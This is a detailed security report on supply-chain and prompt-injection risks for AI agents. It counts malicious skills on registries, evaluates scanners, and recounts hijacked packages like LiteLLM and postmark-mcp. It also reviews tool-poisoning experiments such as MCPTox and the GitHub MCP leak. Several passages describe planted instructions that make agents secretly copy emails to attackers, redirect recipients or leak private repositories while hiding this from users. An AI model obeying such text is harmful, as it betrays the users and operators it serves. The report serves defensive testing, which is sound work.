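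This problem affects the 3.0% figure for ClawHub less, because Li and colleagues judged the dependency cases by hand. A second reviewer agreed with the first on 49 of 50 sampled skills, but two people can miss the same indirect call, and the team tested only 14 of the cases by running them. The figure is probably reliable as evidence that reachable flaws are generally rare, but less so for judging any single skill.

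Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski suggest a third verdict, "unknown", for cases where the map of calls looks incomplete. Their rule for spotting such cases caught 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema but none of the five security findings, so a person would still have to check the important ones. For outdated packages, the travel firm often doesn't need to work out whether an attacker can reach the flaw. When skills were published on ClawHub with an already public vulnerability, a fixed version of the package existed in 98.6% of cases. Installing the fixed version and checking that the skill still works will usually take less time than proving that no attacker can reach the old one.

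## Malicious skills in public registries

Li and colleagues looked for mistakes by well-meaning ClawHub authors. Other authors upload skills to steal passwords or money, and those skills may contain no mistakes. Security researchers have counted these malicious skills several times, and their results range from about one skill in 600 to about one in six.

### What each count measures

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, applied the strictest standard of proof. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, the same marketplaces the earlier scan for suspicious patterns covered. Pattern searches and a language model picked out 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 showed at least one warning sign, such as sending the bait to an outside address. Two researchers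 reviewed the 762 by hand and agreed that 157, or 0.16% of the collection, were malicious.

The security company Koi found a far higher figure for ClawHub, the official marketplace of the open-source personal agent OpenClaw. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the site, which found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a Koi researcher checked every finding. Koi sells protection against such skills, but it published the names of all 341, so others can check its work.

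Two more results are second-hand. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a Snyk scan of ClawHub, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early estimate by Bitdefender.

| Who counted | Registry and date | Malicious skills | Rate | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | Two reviewers, after a sandbox run |
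| Snyk | ClawHub | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | Confirmed malicious payload |
| Koi, updated count | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | 824 of over 10,700 | About 7.7% | Koi's continued scanning |
| Koi, first count | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% | One researcher checked each finding |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, first weeks after release | Share only | About 17% | Malicious payload |

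Much of the gap between Liu's figure and Koi's comes from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc and to which it attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found. The other six are 0.21% of the 2,857 skills Koi audited, which is close to Liu's rate. Those six may not all be separate cases, because three of them fetched malware from a server that ClawHavoc also used. Liu's result also depends on one attacker, who published 85 of the 157 confirmed skills (54.1%), each imitating a different brand. Without that attacker, the rate would be 0.07%.

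The registries also collect skills differently. The two marketplaces Liu studied mostly index skills from public GitHub repositories, probably including many that nobody promotes to strangers. ClawHub accepts uploads, and at the time of Koi's audit it required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News. An attacker could therefore upload the same skill dozens of times under slightly different names, and each copy raised the rate of malicious skills.

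Liu's strict standard also misses some malicious skills. Each sandbox run lasted at most 60 seconds, so it would not catch an attack that waits longer. The researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 78 more skills were malicious and the rate rises to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired. A trigger alone doesn't prove malice, but if every skill with one were malicious, the rate would be about 4%.

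Percentages can differ widely even for one campaign. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement by Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. Koi's February update gives almost the same number of malicious skills but a rate of about 7.7%. Cisco's figures imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, so its percentage is probably based on an older count of the registry. Koi's rate fell between its two counts, although the number of malicious skills more than doubled.

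Counts without a denominator are even harder to use. SlowMist, another security company, reported 472 malicious skills, which can't be turned into a rate without the number it examined. The count may also overlap with Koi's, since a SlowMist statement in ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog* (2026) cites Koi's 341. The same applies to the 1,184 skills that *MalSkillBench* credits to the Chinese security company Antiy. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* concerns the campaign that Koi named, so adding the totals would count many skills twice.

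The probability that the travel firm's itinerary skill is malicious depends on how the firm chose it, so none of these rates measures it. An employee who mistypes a name and installs the first result runs a much higher risk than one who follows a link from a publisher the firm already knows.

### Malware presented as a prerequisite

Most ClawHavoc skills look like useful tools, such as a video summariser or a link to Google's office software. The "Prerequisites" section of their documentation claims that the skill needs a helper program called openclaw-agent. On Windows, the victim downloads the program in a password-protected archive, which automatic virus scanners can't open. On a Mac, the victim copies a command from a web page into a terminal. Part of the command is encoded, so a reader can't easily see that it downloads a program from the attackers' server and runs it.

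Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. The trick works on a person who follows the fake installation instructions, and it may also work on an agent with a command shell, which can follow them itself during a task.

*MalSkillBench* includes 703 malicious skills that attackers published on ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) rely on a fake prerequisite. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 (81%). The collection method exaggerates this concentration, because the researchers started from public reports of malicious skills and then searched for others by the same accounts. But Koi audited the whole registry and found an even higher share in one campaign, so the concentration can't be only a product of the method. The paper's abstract overstates the role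 of a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign when it says that campaign dominates the sample, since the paper counts only 247 skills (35%) that target cryptocurrency.

Most of the malware in these skills is old. One skill that poses as a calculator opens a remote connection for the attacker, using nearly the same code as a malicious package on PyPI, the main Python registry. But a malicious package usually runs when somebody installs or imports it, whereas a malicious skill can run later, while the agent is working on a task. A request for a password can then look like a login step, and copying a folder can look like preparation for the task.

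Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) attack the agent itself in ways that have no equivalent in ordinary packages. One of them, project-init, adds an entry to the settings of the programming agent Claude Code that makes every new session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never invokes the skill again. A firm that removes such a skill therefore also has to check its agents' settings.

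These attacks are more common in Liu's collection, where the text of 16 of the 157 skills (10.2%) overrides the agent's instructions without using remote scripts. An email skill, for example, tells the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages and not to mention it to the user. If the travel firm installed such a skill, its agent could leak client correspondence without running any malicious program. Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the harmful elements in the 157 skills were in `SKILL.md` and 8.5% were in scripts, so a tester who scans only the scripts would miss most of the evidence.

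Many of the known malicious skills are easy to detect because they come from a few campaigns. The 85 brand imitations in Liu's collection share 26 identical lines, so a simple text search would find them all. But a firm that tests only for known campaigns has no protection against a careful attacker who publishes a single skill. In one of Liu's cases, somebody copied a genuine 484-line presentation skill and added three lines that make the agent run a "backup" script, which uploads the user's files to an outside server. The quickest way to spot this would be to compare the copy with the original.

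### How well scanners detect malicious skills

Firms and registries use scanners because they can't review every skill by hand. *MalSkillBench* tested nine scanners made for skills, some of them in two modes, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that the researchers treated as benign. Only 703 of the malicious skills are real attacks. The researchers had a language model create another 3,214 by hiding known attacks in genuine skills, and took the other 27 from the scanners' own test suites.

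Generated skills were kept only if they passed a check while an agent ran them. For attacks that rely on instructions, however, a skill also passed if the agent recognised and refused its instructions, so some of these "verified" attacks would have failed against that agent.

In its language-model mode, the scanner Sentry found 98.4% of the malicious skills, the highest share, but it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign ones (23.4%). The results for four other scanners show how much a score can depend on the test set.

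| Scanner | Found in the whole benchmark | Found among the 703 real attacks | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many antivirus engines, does well on the real attacks because most of them deliver known malware. It found 99.3% of the skills that deliver known malware, but only three of the 33 that steal passwords or keys in other ways. Its very low false-alarm rate may be misleadingly low, because the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which has used VirusTotal since early 2026. Skills that VirusTotal had wrongly blocked would be unlikely to appear among them.

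Most scanners find it harder to detect attacks written in plain language. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the attacks that rely on malicious code but only 74.8% of those that rely on instructions. Legitimate skills also give the agent a role, rules and a required answer format, so a scanner has to judge whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. In the results section of *MalSkillBench*, Sentry's full mode found 97.6% of the instruction-based attacks, which contradicts the abstract's claim that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on them.

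A second evaluation suggests that real attacks differ considerably between collections. Ou and colleagues ran seven scanner configurations on Liu's 157 confirmed malicious skills, and the configurations found between 7.1% and 89.2% of them. SkillWard found the fewest, although it had found 60.7% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. Ou and colleagues generally used small language models for the scanners that need one, so those scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table. Their own tool, SkillLite, found 73.7% of Liu's skills and flagged 4.8% of the benign ones.

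*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of popular ClawHub skills failed its audit, which blocks a skill if it fails any one of several checks. An audit this strict is useful for finding skills that deserve a closer look, but its failure rate does not measure how many skill authors intend harm.

The value of an alert also depends on how common malicious skills are. Suppose a registry scans 10,000 skills with Sentry's full mode. At Liu's rate of 0.16%, Sentry would flag nearly all of the 16 malicious skills and about 2,300 harmless ones, so reviewers would read about 150 flagged skills for each malicious one. At Koi's rate of 11.9%, they would read about three.

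If the travel firm wants to install ten skills, the same scanner would raise two or three false alarms, and somebody could read those skills in full. A firm can therefore use a sensitive scanner that would overwhelm a registry's reviewers. However, it shouldn't treat a clean result from a signature-based scanner as proof that a skill is safe, especially if the skill is mainly text.

### What changes after the check

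After the first campaigns, ClawHub added VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One hid its malicious command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Two others used almost the same method as ClawHavoc, a fake prerequisite and an encoded command, but with a new server and new malware. ClawHub's checks passed one of these two and gave no verdict on the other.

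These five cases show that a scanner that relies on known files and addresses can miss an attack even when researchers described its method months earlier. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Unit 42 reported only the skills that got through.

Review has a more basic limit with a skill called money-radar, which offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time an agent used it, the skill first downloaded a list of about 60 financial products from its publisher's website. The list contained links that earned the publisher a commission, and the skill's instructions required the agent to always use them. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the skill, so a reviewer who approved both in March could not know what the skill would recommend in April.

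The security firm AIR demonstrated the same problem in June 2026 with a skill that linked to outside content, which changed after the skill passed review. AIR claims that the demonstration reached 26,000 agents. The weakness exists even if that number is too high.

A check at installation can cover only the content that exists at that moment, however good the scanner is. If the travel firm keeps its own copy of the itinerary skill and refuses automatic updates, the author can't change the copied files. But if those files tell the agent to read a timetable from a website, whoever controls the website can add harmful content after the check. The same risk applies to a script that downloads another script.

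Unit 42 recommends that organisations monitor outgoing connections and compare them with a skill's documentation. This would expose a skill that secretly contacts an unknown server, but it would be less useful against money-radar, whose instructions openly named the website. A firm can instead save the outside content with its copy of the skill, or allow the skill to contact only addresses it has approved. An approved website can still start serving malicious content, so testers should also try the agent with a malicious stand-in for the website, as they would for the mail server.

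The number of people affected by a campaign is harder to establish than the number of skills involved. The figure of 1.7 million given for an August 2026 campaign on skills.sh, another registry, counts installs rather than users. The number of people could be far smaller, because one person may install a skill on several machines and automated systems may reinstall it every time they build a program. The travel firm would find a record of which skills and versions its own agents have installed more useful than any such total, because it could check that record against the list of malicious skills on the day somebody publishes the list.

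## Hijacked packages, updates and templates

Most of the malicious skills on ClawHub were harmful when first uploaded. An attacker can also take over a component that operators already use, or publish one that works properly until enough people depend on it. The harmful version then reaches agents as an ordinary update. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) contrasts this with most of the malware on the registry, which comes in new packages that still have to attract victims.

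The hostile code in the four attacks below got in by different routes, and a check that would have exposed one attack could miss another.

### A mail server that copied every message

The closest real counterpart to the travel firm's mail server is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark. Postmark offers its own MCP server on GitHub but had never published it on npm. Somebody else published it there under the same name. Postmark says the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" before adding a back door in version 1.0.16. From then on, the package sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. Koi, which disclosed the attack, says the change took one line of code.

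The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September 2025. OSV, a database of vulnerable and malicious packages, published a public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), nine days later, on 26 September. Koi claims that its own product flagged the new version immediately, but anyone who relied on public lists had to wait. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working and copying mail.

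Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20% were in active use, and treats each as a separate organisation that sends 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email company, reports only 1,643 downloads in total. If that is right, the package can't have had 1,500 downloads a week for long, and some of those downloads were probably of the clean versions. Neither figure measures how many messages the attacker received.

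A careful review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, but comparing it with version 1.0.16 would have exposed the extra line. Testers could also have caught the attack without reading any code, by sending an email through the agent and checking the mail service's log for unexpected recipients. The log matters because the intended recipient can't see a hidden copy and the agent receives only a message that the email was sent. Testers would have had to repeat this test after the update. Asking Postmark whether the package was theirs before installing it would have been simpler.

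### LiteLLM and the stolen release credentials

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Some agent frameworks and MCP servers depend on it, so an operator may have installed it without knowing. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI.

The attackers probably got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's release process ran Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities, without specifying a version. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that all steps of the release process shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing new versions. They believe the altered scanner gave the attackers these passwords. The attackers could then upload packages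 straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, a component that passes requests on to models. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even during installation, so the attackers could steal a machine's credentials before any program had used LiteLLM. Both versions collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

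FutureSearch, which builds research agents, was the first to report the attack on LiteLLM to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts that an MCP plugin in the programming tool Cursor had pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency. A mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated. Without that mistake, the theft could have gone unnoticed for longer.

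The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further downloads, and over 119,000 downloads. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's figures are consistent with each other. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would be about 258,000 installs of all versions in 152 minutes. The malicious downloads are 46% of that, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installs simply fetch the newest version. PyPI's total is too high for a 46-minute window, in which there would normally be only about 78,000 installs of any version.

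PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, which is later than the quarantine time FutureSearch gives. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate, since it carried out the quarantine itself. Other accounts have since mixed the two sets of figures. For example, *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) combines about 47,000 downloads with an exposure of three hours.

Like the skills.sh install count, these figures measure downloads, not victims, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy server. FutureSearch reports minimal damage to itself and no leak of its users' data. The full harm is harder to establish because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it, and an attacker may use it months later against a different system.

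Software composition analysis would have found nothing wrong with the two LiteLLM versions until somebody listed them as malicious. Comparing them with the source code would have exposed them, because LiteLLM's GitHub repository contained neither the malicious files nor a release with either version number. The company later used this kind of comparison to clear its previous 20 releases.

Few operators will compare every update with its source, but they can avoid installing new versions automatically. FutureSearch found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe because it specifies exact versions. The travel firm's testers can check for this weakness at any time by rebuilding the agent from scratch and looking for package versions that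 nobody has approved. This tests the firm's update settings, which count as a part it builds, although the packages come from others.

### An official release with an outsider's code

In July 2025, Amazon distributed hostile code in an official update to Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant that people install as an extension to the code editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to an access token with excessive rights in the extension's build settings. An attacker used the token to add code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

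The code ran when the extension started. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, states that the code was intended to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the inserted commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. These accounts suggest that the attacker wanted the victim's own assistant to do the damage.

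A syntax error stopped the call from working, and AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' environments. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July and replaced the altered version, 1.84.0, with 1.85.0. The bulletin gives no release date for 1.84.0, so it doesn't show how long users had it.

Comparing the release with its source code, which works for LiteLLM, would not have caught this attack, because the hostile code was in Amazon's official repository. A sandbox trial might also have shown little, because the error that protected users would have kept the code from doing anything visible. Someone who read the changes between the two versions could have found it. An operator who doesn't have time for that can at least limit the damage by running the assistant under an account that cannot delete cloud resources.

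### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of which repository and automated process produced a package. It should expose a package like postmark-mcp, because an impostor can't produce a record that names Postmark's repository. It should also expose an upload that skips the normal release process, as the malicious LiteLLM versions did.

In May 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance in an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The attack belongs to a series called Shai-Hulud, whose malware is a worm that steals credentials and uses them to infect more packages. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers compromised 84 releases of 42 TanStack packages on 11 May, and the worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI, which makes language models. SLSA is a framework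 that sets levels of protection for how software is built.

The attack began when an outsider proposed a code change. TanStack's automatic checks ran the proposed code with the trusted repository's privileges, and the code left altered files in a shared cache (a store of files that later builds reuse). When the genuine release process loaded those files, the hostile code in them took a short-lived publishing credential from the computer's memory and used it to upload the packages. According to TanStack's timeline, reproduced by TraeAI, the attacker had renamed a copy of the repository so that searches for copies would miss it, and had signed the malicious change with a false identity called "claude".

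An outside researcher published an analysis about 20 minutes after the first malicious upload. As with LiteLLM, the harm continued after the packages were removed. Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware* reports that Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, missed one credential when replacing the others, and attackers used that credential to copy private repositories. The company says outside investigators found no evidence of tampering with the code it delivers to users.

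The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository and its usual release process, so a firm that checked both would have accepted the packages. StepSecurity, a security company cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the packages had SLSA Level 3 provenance, but SLSA disputes this. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record, and npm's built-in provenance reaches that level. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and from reaching the signing credentials, and TanStack's build service did neither.

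SLSA has an interest in defending its own scheme, but its argument here is sound, because the attack needed a cache that a stranger's code could alter. But Level 3 wouldn't solve the whole problem, since, as SLSA says, it doesn't show whether the source code is malicious. A Level 3 build of the altered Amazon Q code would have produced an equally valid record.

SLSA also points out that both release runs that published TanStack's malicious packages ended in failure. TanStack's own tests had found a problem, but the packages were already on npm. An alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. Only the maintainers could easily have set up such an alert, but a customer could compare the package with a clean build made elsewhere from the same source, if the project's builds are repeatable enough for the results to match.

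The table shows how four checks would probably have performed on release day. Checking a database of known vulnerabilities would have missed all four attacks.

| Check on a new version | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM | Amazon Q | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the package with its official source | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Require provenance from the official repository | Finds it | Finds it, if earlier releases had provenance | Misses it | Misses it |
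| Wait three days before installing | Misses it | Avoids it | Unclear | Avoids it |
| Read every change since the last version | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |

Reading every change is the most effective of the four checks because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. It also takes the most work, and a tired reviewer could miss a malicious line in a large update. The travel firm could reserve it for components that handle mail, money or credentials, and use the other three for everything else.

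### How far pinning and waiting help

Pinning a dependency means specifying exactly which version a program may install. Pinning would have protected an operator against all four attacks, as long as nobody approved the malicious version. But some version labels, such as GitHub tags, can be moved to different code. Akamai reports that the attackers who tampered with Trivy pushed malicious commits to 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub add-on. A team that had pinned one of those 76 tags would still have run the malicious code.

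A stronger pin includes a hash, a short value calculated from the package's contents, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match it. PyPI stresses that `pip freeze` doesn't provide this protection, because it records only names and version numbers. Pinned versions also keep their known flaws until somebody updates them, as seen in the lists that authors copied between ClawHub skills. A pin can't fix the version of a remote MCP server, because the server's developer controls that version.

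PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases until they are a few days old. The campaign that hit LiteLLM also hit telnyx, another Python package, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. A three-day cooldown would have protected users of both packages, but not users of postmark-mcp. Cooldowns also delay fixes, so PyPI advises operators to let urgent security updates through.

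One objection to cooldowns is that attacks would take longer to discover if everybody waited. The LiteLLM case supports this, because FutureSearch noticed the malware only after installing it. But Koi found postmark-mcp by analysing new releases, and specialists can do that while others wait. A travel firm has no particular reason to be among the first to install an update, unless it fixes a flaw that attackers can reach in the firm's agent.

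Testers who try new packages in a sandbox should import them as well as install them, then run the agent's normal tasks with false credentials as bait. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the malicious code in TanStack's packages could run automatically during installation. In July 2026, however, attackers republished five versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing and generating web services. According to Microsoft (2026), the harmful code in this attack arrived when a program imported the package, so a test that covered only installation would have missed it.

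Maintainers can reduce the risk by replacing long-lived passwords with Trusted Publishing, in which a registry accepts uploads from one approved release process and issues credentials that soon expire. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, since the attackers would have had to compromise the release process. Seven weeks after that attack, the TanStack attackers did compromise a release process.

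Trusted Publishing also had a flaw. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes research by the security company Bloom, which found that npm identified an approved repository by its name and not by its permanent ID number. A repository name can pass to a new owner, so an attacker could potentially publish a package without stealing any credentials. More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

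### Packages that the agent chooses

In the cases so far, a person or a program chose the package, either directly or as a dependency of another package. An agent with a command shell can also choose packages while it works. For example, if the travel firm's agent needs to read an unusual timetable format, it may install a library to do so.

Bloom's figures, reported by Adebayo, suggest that AI agents now routinely install packages on company computers. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and can install almost 350 on a developer's machine, not counting the dependencies those packages bring in. The figures come from a security vendor's own customers, so they may not be typical. But most firms couldn't review even a much smaller number by hand.

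The model can also suggest a package that doesn't exist. Language models generate likely text, and a likely package name may not belong to a real package. For example, a model asked to read timetables might suggest `timetable-reader` because many real packages have names of that form. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker predicts the name, registers it first and uploads malware under it. The same command then installs the malware, with no error message to warn the agent.

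The attacker needs a package name that the model will suggest again, because a name that rarely comes up is of little use. They can look for one by giving the same model many ordinary programming tasks, noting which nonexistent packages it recommends, and repeating the tasks to see which names recur. An operator's exposure therefore depends on how often its model invents package names, how often it repeats them, and whether its agent can install packages without approval. The first two can change with every new model, so rates measured on one model are a poor guide to the next.

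Several of the usual defences don't work well here. The agent can check that the name is in the registry, but the attacker may have registered it. The attacker's package can have valid provenance, since it does come from the attacker's repository. A lock file, which records the exact versions of approved packages, doesn't cover a package that nobody has approved. A cooldown helps only if the attacker registered the name in the last few days.

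The firm's testers can measure the problem directly by giving the agent realistic tasks in a sealed-off environment, repeating each task perhaps 50 times, and recording every package the agent tries to install. An attacker could exploit any name that isn't in the registry, particularly one that comes up repeatedly. The travel agent has little need to install software, so the firm could block installation. A programming agent needs more freedom, and its operator could restrict it to a private registry of approved packages.

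### Chat templates, shared prompts and configuration

A chat template is a short program that joins the messages from the operator, the user and the tools into the single text the model reads, and marks where each message begins. With open models, which anyone can download and run, the template often comes in the same file as the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

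A template can contain conditions as well as fixed text. Somebody who republishes a popular model could change an agent's behaviour without altering the weights, by editing the template so that it adds an instruction whenever a conversation mentions a payment. The model might treat this text as part of the operator's instructions, and the user wouldn't see it.

That limits what an ordinary model test can find. A comparison of the weights would show no difference. The model would probably also do well on tests of its general abilities, unless one of them mentioned a payment. Testers who loaded the weights into software that uses its own template would never run the altered one. To find the change, testers could read the template and compare it with the original developer's version. They could also print the complete text the model receives and look for sentences that nobody at the firm wrote.

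The travel firm rents its model, so the AI company controls the chat template and the firm can't inspect it. The firm's own risk is in the prompt it copied from a public repository. People also share prompts through online hubs, and a program can either save a copy or fetch the current version each time it runs. A fetched prompt can change without notice, like the product list in the money-radar skill, but it has more influence because it becomes part of the agent's standing instructions. Testers should therefore check both what the prompt contains today and where the agent gets it from when it starts.

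Configuration files and starter projects can do harm without the model's involvement. Kodathala mentions CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in a popular programming agent that let a repository include malicious settings, which ran when the agent opened it. A developer who copied someone else's starter project could have been attacked just by opening the copy. The prompt-template flaw in spacy-llm also let an attacker run code. These two records show that an attack can come through a template or a settings file, but unlike the reports on postmark-mcp and LiteLLM, they aren't evidence that anyone has done this to real users.

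### What an operator can learn from single cases

A case report can prove that an attack route exists and explain how it works. One good example is enough to refute a general rule, such as that official releases are safe or that valid provenance means a package is harmless. The LiteLLM case also refutes the assumption that an installed package does nothing until a program uses it.

Cases can't show how common such attacks are. Estimating that would require knowing how many updates to established packages appear in a year and how many are malicious, including undetected ones. The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. The malware in LiteLLM crashed a machine, and the code in Amazon Q didn't work. An attack by someone competent who targets a few companies and avoids such mistakes is much less likely to appear in a public report. The short detection times for LiteLLM and TanStack may also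 be misleading, because many people install these packages and several security companies watch them, while the travel firm's itinerary skill may have only a few dozen users.

The firm can still turn these cases into a test. Its testers could set up a private copy of a registry and publish a harmless, marked update there to a package the travel agent uses. They would then see whether the agent installs the update without approval, whether anybody notices, and how long the firm takes to find and remove every copy.

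## Experiments with hostile tools

An agent can leak private data even when nobody has tampered with any of its tools. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a report by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates this with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents read and change a user's code repositories.

In the demonstration, a user with one public repository and several private ones had connected the server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public GitHub repository. The attacker filed one complaining that the project's author wasn't well known and asking the reader to look through all the author's repositories and add a chapter about him. The user then told the agent to look at the open issues. The model, Claude 4 Opus, followed the attacker's request, read the private repositories and put what it found into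 a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leaked details included the user's salary and his plan to move to South America.

Testers who examined only the server would have found nothing wrong with any of these steps. The server returned the issue accurately and created the pull request the agent requested. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that it could read the private repositories because it works on the user's own account. Invariant Labs says that the server's code is not at fault. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that the server supplied all three things that, under his rule, make data theft possible: private data, hostile instructions and a way to send the data out. Testers would see the attack only by running the server together with a model and a hostile issue.

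Testers should run agents with the settings that employees actually use. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

GitHub has since added protections to the server. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls on public repositories for exposed secrets, such as login credentials. This probably wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced Lockdown mode, which, according to GitHub's documentation, hides issues and comments in public repositories unless the people who wrote them have permission to change the code.

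Lockdown mode would have hidden the attacker's issue, which weakens Invariant Labs' claim that GitHub couldn't solve the problem on the server alone. But lockdown mode also hides every genuine bug report from a stranger. The travel firm would have the same problem if its mail server showed the agent only messages from known senders, because the agent wouldn't see email from new clients.

Testing the server by itself is still worthwhile. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) records a flaw in Lockdown mode. When several people shared a server over HTTP, the server ran the mode's checks for all of them with the first user's credentials. Testers could find this flaw with two accounts and no model.

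### Hostile descriptions and responses

Tool poisoning puts hostile text in a tool's description, whereas in the GitHub attack the text was in what a tool returned. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested tool poisoning on 20 model configurations in *MCPTox*, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and 1,348 test cases they wrote with the help of language models.

Each case adds one poisoned tool to a real server's list and gives the agent an ordinary request. In one example, the poisoned tool's description includes an instruction to change the recipient of every email to a "proxy" address, supposedly for secure routing. When the user asks the agent to email John, the attack succeeds if the agent calls the genuine email tool with the attacker's address. The poisoned tool never runs, so a tester who watched only that tool would see nothing suspicious.

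The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate was 72.8% for o1-mini, 70.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 61.8% for GPT-4o mini, 59.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lowest was 5.1%, for a mid-sized Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode switched off. Attacks that changed one input to a tool call the user wanted, such as an email address, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases.

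Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their Qwen3 results support this, with an average attack success rate across four model sizes of 15% without reasoning and about 45% with it. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) adds that some attacks on smaller models failed only because the models couldn't complete the several steps involved. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a model's limited ability rather than its caution.

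Fang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*, put hostile prompts in both tool descriptions and tool responses. Their agents worked in a simulated online shop and a text-based crafting game. The researchers averaged each result over 240 trials, testing six prompts in both places on each of 20 tasks. Attacks with no disguise succeeded at rates from 10% against the model Doubao-1.5-Pro to 67% against Qwen3-14B.

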